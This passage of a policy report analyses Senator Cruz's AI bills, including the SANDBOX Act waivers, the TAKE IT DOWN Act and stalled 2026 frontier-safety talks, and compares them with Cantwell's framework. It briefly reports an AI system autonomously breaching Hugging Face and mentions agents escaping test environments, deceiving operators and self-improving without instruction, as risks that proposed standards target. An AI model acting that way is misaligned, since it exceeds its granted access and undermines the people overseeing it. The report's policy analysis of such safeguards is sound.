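Prairie Freight can appeal a refusal to OSTP. If it appeals on July 1, OSTP must decide by August 30 whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the department's concerns. If OSTP thinks so, it approves the waiver over the department's refusal. When OSTP is the applicant, it rules on its own request in the same way.

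The waiver still needs a written agreement, which OSTP must provide within 45 days, by October 14. Prairie Freight signs it with both OSTP and the department. The bill has no provision for an agency that refuses to sign after OSTP overrules it. That gap might give the department some leverage, although the president can fire the transportation secretary.

If everyone signs on October 14, 2027, the waiver runs for two years. Prairie Freight must report to OSTP on risks, accidents and benefits by November 23, 2027, November 13, 2028, and September 14, 2029. It must also tell consumers, on a public website or in a similar way, that it is in the program and what the risks are.

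The company has 72 hours to report an incident that harms "the health and safety of a consumer" or causes economic damage. A motorist hurt in a collision with a stopped Prairie Freight truck is not obviously a consumer of the company's services, so the agreement would need to explicitly require reports of such injuries.

To renew its waiver, Prairie Freight must notify OSTP by September 14, 2029. OSTP must grant the renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and failed to fix the problem. The Department of Transportation has no vote on the renewal. With four renewals, the waiver would last ten years, until October 14, 2037. The program ends on January 1, 2039, twelve years after it opened.

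OSTP can end a waiver early only if the company breaks the agreement, and it must first give the company at least 30 days to correct the problem. The bill has no emergency procedure for a company that follows its agreement but turns out to be dangerous, so a careful agency would try to write one into the agreement.

### From a waiver to a repeal

Each May, OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could act on some or all of the list through a joint resolution, with short deadlines for committees and two hours of debate in the House. OSTP would also report every year on who received waivers, how many consumers they affected, and what benefits and harms resulted.

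The repeal procedure seems intended to be free of filibusters, as Kraus describes it, but the bill as introduced only prevents a filibuster of the motion to take up the resolution. It doesn't limit the Senate debate that follows, so opponents might still be able to block the resolution itself.

The timing is a larger weakness. OSTP could recommend repealing the warning-triangle rule in May 2028, when Prairie Freight would have had its waiver for less than seven months. A repeal would apply to every truck, including those with human drivers. It would be much more sensible to amend the rule to allow flashing lights on driverless trucks, and Congress could do that under the bill. But as Kraus notes, the bill doesn't favor modifying rules over removing them.

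Another clause requires OSTP to list any rule it thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason." It is unclear whether the faster procedure would cover rules that no company had tested in the sandbox. If it would, the clause is good evidence for the Center for American Progress's complaint, in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, that the bill is a mechanism for broad deregulation.

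### Evidence from existing sandboxes

The supporters' best argument is that many rules predate AI and make little sense when applied to it. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* presents sandboxes as a way to encourage "creative policy change" where old rules hold back new products. Kraus cites a survey commissioned by a trade association in which 44 percent of small American tech businesses developing AI said regulation had delayed their products. The Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, endorsed the bill.

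In *WTAS*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, the group Independent Women praised the framework in a sentence almost identical to one in Cruz's press release.

That release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, cites several precedents. Britain opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and more than fifty countries have since created sandboxes for financial services. Utah started one for legal services in 2020 and one for all industries in 2021. The release gives no results for any of these sandboxes, and their popularity among governments is weak evidence that they work.

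Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the British sandbox than firms that did not enter, so sandboxes probably help startups attract money. The finding doesn't show whether customers were better off. Also, a financial regulator ran that sandbox for its own industry, which is a much narrower job than OSTP would have.

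As an American example, Kratsios cited the first Trump administration's pilot program for commercial drones. He said its data had allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to issue a new rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight. The FAA had only proposed that rule at the time, but the example is still a good one because the trials produced information that the regulator could use. Since the FAA was in charge of both the trials and the rule, the example supports letting agencies run sandboxes but not letting the White House overrule them.

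Sandboxes are also compatible with much heavier regulation than Cruz wants. The EU's AI Act, which he often criticizes, requires member states to set them up.

### Who would decide

At the hearing, Cantwell praised the Action Plan for including standards, research and education, the subjects of bills the committee had approved in 2024. She did not attack the SANDBOX Act, but she asked Kratsios whether a sandbox would mean an "AI Czar" waving a wand every day and "saying no and yes." He answered, "No, no, that sits with the agencies."

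Under Cruz's bill, agencies decide first, but OSTP can reverse a refusal. Kratsios may have been describing the Action Plan's version of a sandbox, but he had told Cruz minutes earlier that he was excited to work on making the approach law. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat whose state had just launched its own AI sandbox, said she was not sure OSTP was the right place for a federal one, "if we need one at all."

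OSTP, which advises the president on science and technology policy, would review judgments about trucks, loans and medical devices made by agencies that specialize in them. Outside review can be useful when an agency is too cautious, but the bill also tasks OSTP with promoting AI, which makes it a poor choice for a neutral reviewer.

Critics also feared favoritism, warning that large companies could make "sweetheart" deals with the White House to escape safety laws (Belanger, *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*, 2025). A critic quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, asked who would get into the sandbox and why.

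The bill has some protections against political deals. OSTP must publish its criteria for assessing risk after taking public comments, and its annual report to Congress must name each participant and include the application materials. But the bill does not address donations or conflicts of interest. Its list of decisions that people can challenge in court also does not expressly include an OSTP approval on appeal, although a court might review one anyway. The fear of political deals is speculative, but the bill would make them fairly easy to arrange.

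### "Not a free pass"

Cruz anticipated the objection that companies would test unsafe products on the public. He told the hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI."

This is partly true. Participants would still have to obey statutes, state laws and every regulation outside their waiver. Consumers could still sue for actual damages or ask a court to order a company to stop. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) quotes Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, accusing Cruz of offering "corporate immunity," which goes too far.

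But Cruz's second statement is wrong about the rules waived for a company, and waiving rules is the bill's purpose. Prairie Freight would be safe from civil and criminal enforcement of the rule requiring warning triangles, though a human driver who failed to put them out would break the law. The bill's protection for lawsuits mentions actual damages but omits punitive damages and fixed sums set by statute. An injured motorist could still sue under state law, but might find it harder to prove negligence if the company had federal permission to ignore the relevant safety rule.

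The public would bear some of the risk without agreeing to it. A shipper could read Prairie Freight's disclosures and hire someone else, but other drivers on the highway would have to rely on how well the agency and OSTP had judged the risk.

### Where the bill stands

The SANDBOX Act has not advanced since Cruz introduced it. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, lists no cosponsors and no further action. As of December 2026, the bill still appears to be in the Commerce Committee, where Cruz sets the markup agenda. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

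In October 2026, Cantwell released her own AI framework, which looks to a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cruz's bill would instead have the government judge the risks of AI products one waiver at a time, without giving it any new capacity to test them.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz had more success when he proposed regulating AI. He sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Amy Klobuchar, and Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. According to Kraus, it was the only major AI bill Congress had passed between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and January 2026.

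The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. For images of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, and the law exempts matters of public concern. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three years for images of minors. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

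The act also requires social media sites and similar platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had a year to set up a removal system. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule. Civil liberties groups warned that people could abuse it to take down lawful speech, because a platform with 48 hours to decide has good reason to delete material before checking the request. That is an odd risk for Cruz to accept, given the framework's concern with censorship.

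The act fits his approach to AI in other ways. It addresses a specific harm with an identifiable victim. Its criminal ban applies to people who misuse AI, and its removal duty applies to platforms that host the results. It doesn't require companies that build image generators to test them, get a license or report to anyone before releasing them.

At the September hearing, Klobuchar described a deepfake of herself that many people believed was real. One platform removed it, another labeled it as AI, and X left it up, where it got more than a million views. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images, so she urged Congress to pass broader protection for people's voices and likenesses. Cruz later objected to a deepfake bill from Blackburn.

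Cruz was more open to new rules when children were at risk. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the committee approved the CHATBOT Act by voice vote in 2026 after adopting a substitute text from Cruz, Schatz and John Curtis, a Utah Republican. It also approved bills on young people's privacy when they use AI and on the safety of AI toys.

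## The 2026 dispute over a law on catastrophic AI risk

In 2026 Cruz helped negotiate a bill on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models yet built. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, such as someone using AI to build a biological weapon. If press reports of its terms are right, it would have given the government more power over AI developers than anything Cruz had supported before. The talks stalled in September, and Cruz then blocked two AI bills from other senators on the Senate floor.

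### Why Congress was alarmed

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball traces the push for new safeguards to an incident in which an OpenAI system, acting autonomously, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI companies also disclosed other safety incidents, and several of their leaders called for slower development of frontier models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was the most outspoken.

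Republicans disagreed about how seriously to take catastrophic AI risk. Trump called the issue a "hoax," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police." Senate Majority Leader John Thune thought the threats were real and wanted "some guardrails."

Several senators had their own plans. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" that companies would control. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported.

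### The talks with Thune and Klobuchar

Cruz was negotiating with Thune and with Amy Klobuchar, his partner on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Thune and Klobuchar had steered an AI accountability bill through the Commerce Committee in the previous Congress, and aides told Roll Call that the new bill built on it.

Cruz had scheduled a markup before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. An agreement looked close in early September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described renewed disputes over how far the bill should go. Cantwell, who had given feedback but was not a negotiator, had just raised concerns publicly.

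The senators did not publish a text, so most of what is known about the bill comes from people who would not give their names. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added a detail from an aide and a lobbyist. These are the main terms they described:

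- **Duty of care.** Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This came from the two Senate aides.
- **Proof of precautions.** The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The aide and the lobbyist said senators were still debating this power.
- **Blocking a release.** The government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The extent of this power was also unsettled.
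- **Preemption.** The bill would override state AI laws.

The senators have said less on the record. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Later in September, Cruz also said that federal standards would have to deal with state laws, which makes the report about preemption credible.

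Under a duty of care, the law would set the goal and each developer would decide which tests and safeguards were reasonable. This approach fits Cruz's dislike of detailed rules and suits a technology that changes every few months. But nobody would know exactly what the duty required until a regulator or a court decided, and a decision after a catastrophe would come too late. The power to demand proof would help because it would let the commerce secretary question a company's precautions before anything went wrong.

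The power to block a release differs somewhat from the "prior approval" that Cruz attacked in May 2025. Prior approval makes a company wait for the government's permission, whereas a blocking power lets it release its model unless the government intervenes, so a slow or understaffed agency doesn't delay releases. The result is much the same for a model that the government wants to stop. If Cruz accepted this term, his position had changed considerably in sixteen months, but it is unclear which of the three senators wanted it.

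### Who should test the models

According to Stan, the main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted government experts involved. Cruz said later in the month that he would prefer a role for "independent judges."

Cruz's phrase may refer to outside evaluators who would judge models in place of a federal agency, or to actual judges, which would fit the reported right to challenge a decision in federal court. An outside evaluator can examine a model before its release, while a court would mostly review whether the government had acted lawfully and had enough evidence.

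There are decent arguments for both government and private testing. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, which private testers mostly lack and the government has good reason not to share. A government tester also has no commercial stake in the result. But many of the people who know the most about frontier models work outside government, and an agency that answers to the president could go easy on a company he likes or punish one he doesn't. Private testers have a conflict of interest too if the developers choose and pay them.

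### The standstill

By September 15 both Republican negotiators sounded doubtful. Thune wondered whether the bill would get "any traction," and Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup but added, "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" The next day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

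On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that without a bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck," the session between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. "I'm frustrated by that," he said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

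Cruz had some control over the delay, since he could have published a draft and let the committee settle its disagreements through amendments at a markup. But his reason for waiting was serious, because a bill without Democratic support would probably have died in a filibuster. Trump's opposition to federal legislation on AI safety was another obstacle.

### Cruz blocks Warner's AI Safety Board

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) gives its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Cruz's objection was enough to block its passage.

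Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers of frontier models would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before its release. This requirement would not have to delay a release if the company was still running its own tests during that time.

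The bill would also have given developers 30 days to report a safety or security incident, but only 72 hours if the incident was an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call's account of the bill doesn't mention a power to block a release outright, though enforceable standards could have much the same effect on a model that failed to meet them.

Warner mainly argued that Congress needed to act urgently. He said he had "pared down" the bill as far as possible and had not met a senator in either party who thought it was acceptable for Congress to do nothing. He also argued that safety had to come first because a failure there could overwhelm the work on jobs, liability and national security. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, said he did not want to rely on voluntary rules because AI companies were heading toward some of the largest stock offerings in history and would be tempted to maximize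 their value instead of regulating themselves.

Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He also complained that it did not deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws," which he had also cited in arguing for the moratorium that the Senate removed 99–1. He again described AI as a race with China and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner."

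Cruz's objection to haste was fair, because Warner's bill did not yet have a number and passing it by unanimous consent would have created a new regulator without a recorded vote or any chance to amend the text. But such bills normally go through the Commerce Committee, where Cruz controlled the agenda and had just ruled out a markup before the election. His complaint about closed lawmaking also applied to his own talks, which had produced no public text and did not include his committee's senior Democrat.

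The objection to agency power is harder to assess. Aides had described a draft from Cruz's talks that would let the commerce secretary question developers and let the government block their models. If that account is accurate, the two bills differed less in how much power they gave the government than in how they limited it. Cruz's side of the talks offered companies a chance to argue their case in court and relief from state laws. His argument about state laws was also stronger than it had been in 2025, because Congress was now discussing federal rules to replace them.

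Warner said two days later that he would keep pushing the bill. Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the issue after the election, or to return sooner if AI caused a catastrophe.

### The White House accord

Also on September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement in which the companies promised stronger internal controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of their frontier models. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding."

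The accord gave Republicans who opposed legislation an alternative to point to. Johnson praised its principles but did not commit to writing a law. Thune, Cruz's negotiating partner, called it "a step in the right direction" but said senators were still discussing a law to "codify some safety protections," according to Nichols (2026), in *GOP's lost week*. John Hoeven, a North Dakota Republican, also thought AI needed "the strength of statute," while Rick Scott of Florida said the companies ultimately had to do the right thing themselves. The accord itself stated that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

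### Cruz blocks Blackburn's deepfake bill

On September 30 Cruz blocked a request by fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent. The bill would give every American a federal intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness and let people sue over unauthorized AI imitations. It would do nationally much of what the ELVIS Act does in Tennessee, Blackburn's home state.

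Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, reports that Cruz objected to the bill on free speech grounds, worried that it might cover satire from sites like The Onion or AI images like those Trump shares on social media. Blackburn answered that it did not threaten free speech and was a tool against online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat and co-sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is," with hearings and markups already completed.

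The version that Blackburn and Coons introduced in 2025 exempted satire and parody, so Cruz's example of The Onion is not very persuasive on its own. A stronger argument would have been that a website that fears a lawsuit may take a joke down even if the exemption would protect the comedian in court. Cruz had accepted a similar risk in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, though for a much narrower category of images.

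Coons's point about preparation makes this objection harder to defend than the one to Warner's bill. Cruz had voted for the NO FAKES Act in committee that summer, so he had already had a formal chance to address the speech problem. He told Blackburn he was happy to work with her, "but at least as of now, I object."

The two senators had also disagreed over strategy. Blackburn wanted to combine her bill with preemption and child safety in one large package. According to Raw Story, Cruz told Trump at an Oval Office meeting that the package could not realistically pass the Senate. It included the preemption Cruz had wanted since 2025, though he may have been right that it lacked the votes.

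### Cantwell's six principles

Cantwell released her own plan on October 7. She had said in March that she was "committed" to developing a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). The plan is a framework without legislative text, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out its six principles:

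1. Clear and enforceable federal safety standards for frontier AI.
2. Continuous testing, review and auditing to check that developers meet the standards.
3. Transparency and accountability through disclosure, oversight and consequences.
4. Partnerships between government and industry for the public good.
5. Protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of consequential AI.
6. American leadership in getting other countries to adopt common standards.

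The first three contain most of the plan for catastrophic risk. NIST would write standards covering cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; and AI agents that escape the secure environments where developers test them. It would also write specialized standards for open-source models and update all of its standards as AI changed. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met the standards.

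Developers would have to disclose risks and the steps they were taking to reduce them. They would also have to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which a model improves itself or other models without human instruction. The framework did not specify the penalties. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation.

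On the question that had divided Cruz and Klobuchar, the same aide said that testing whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon might require the government's national security experts, while a third party might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division makes more sense than giving every test to either the government or third parties, but someone would still have to decide who chooses and pays the outside testers.

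Cantwell's position had also changed, from the voluntary standards in her earlier bills to a mandatory audit before release. Such an audit is a form of prior approval, even if an auditor gives the approval instead of an agency. Cruz's warning about prior approval overstated Democrats' plans in 2025, but it fits this plan fairly well.

The table compares Cantwell's plan with what is known of Cruz's position and talks. An asterisk marks terms that rest on unnamed sources.

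| Question | Cruz's position and talks | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards? | Congress would impose a general duty of care, and the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of compliance* | NIST would write specific, mandatory standards |
| Who tests? | Unsettled: Klobuchar wanted government experts, and Cruz wanted "independent judges" | The government and third parties would test continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance |
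| Who can stop a release? | The federal government, subject to a challenge in court* | An auditor, by declining to confirm that the model meets the standards |
| What happens to state law? | Federal law would override it* | Cantwell opposes overriding it if the federal standard is too weak |

If the testers fell behind, the terms reported from Cruz's talks would let a company release its model unless the government stepped in, while Cantwell's framework would block the release until the audit was finished. Her approach is safer if a single bad release could cause a catastrophe, but it causes more needless delay if most of the delayed models turn out to be harmless.

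State law may be the easier disagreement to settle, since Cantwell's opposition to preemption is conditional. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrode state laws. Cantwell could accept preemption if the federal standard were strict enough, but it is less clear whether Cruz would accept such a standard.

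Cantwell found a Republican partner outside the Thune talks, Mike Rounds of South Dakota. In October they wrote to the White House's AI task force and to Michael Kratsios, urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defense, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

### After the election

Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026, so Cruz will lose the chairmanship in January 2027. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and former chair, is in line to replace him. As of early December, her appointment had apparently not been publicly confirmed.

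It is also unclear whether the Commerce Committee will keep its leading role on AI. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress, and that one senator had proposed a select committee on AI. Such a committee could combine work now spread across several committees, but senators would first have to agree on its members and powers, including whether it could send bills to the floor.

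The bill on catastrophic risk was never likely to pass in the lame-duck session. In September, Kennedy predicted that passing an AI bill during the session would probably be "impossible." At the end of that month, Stef Kight of Axios listed AI guardrails among the items the Senate might take up, behind necessities such as funding the government and passing the annual defense bill. As of early December, Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar do not appear to have published a text, and the committee does not appear to have held the markup Cruz had suggested for the session.
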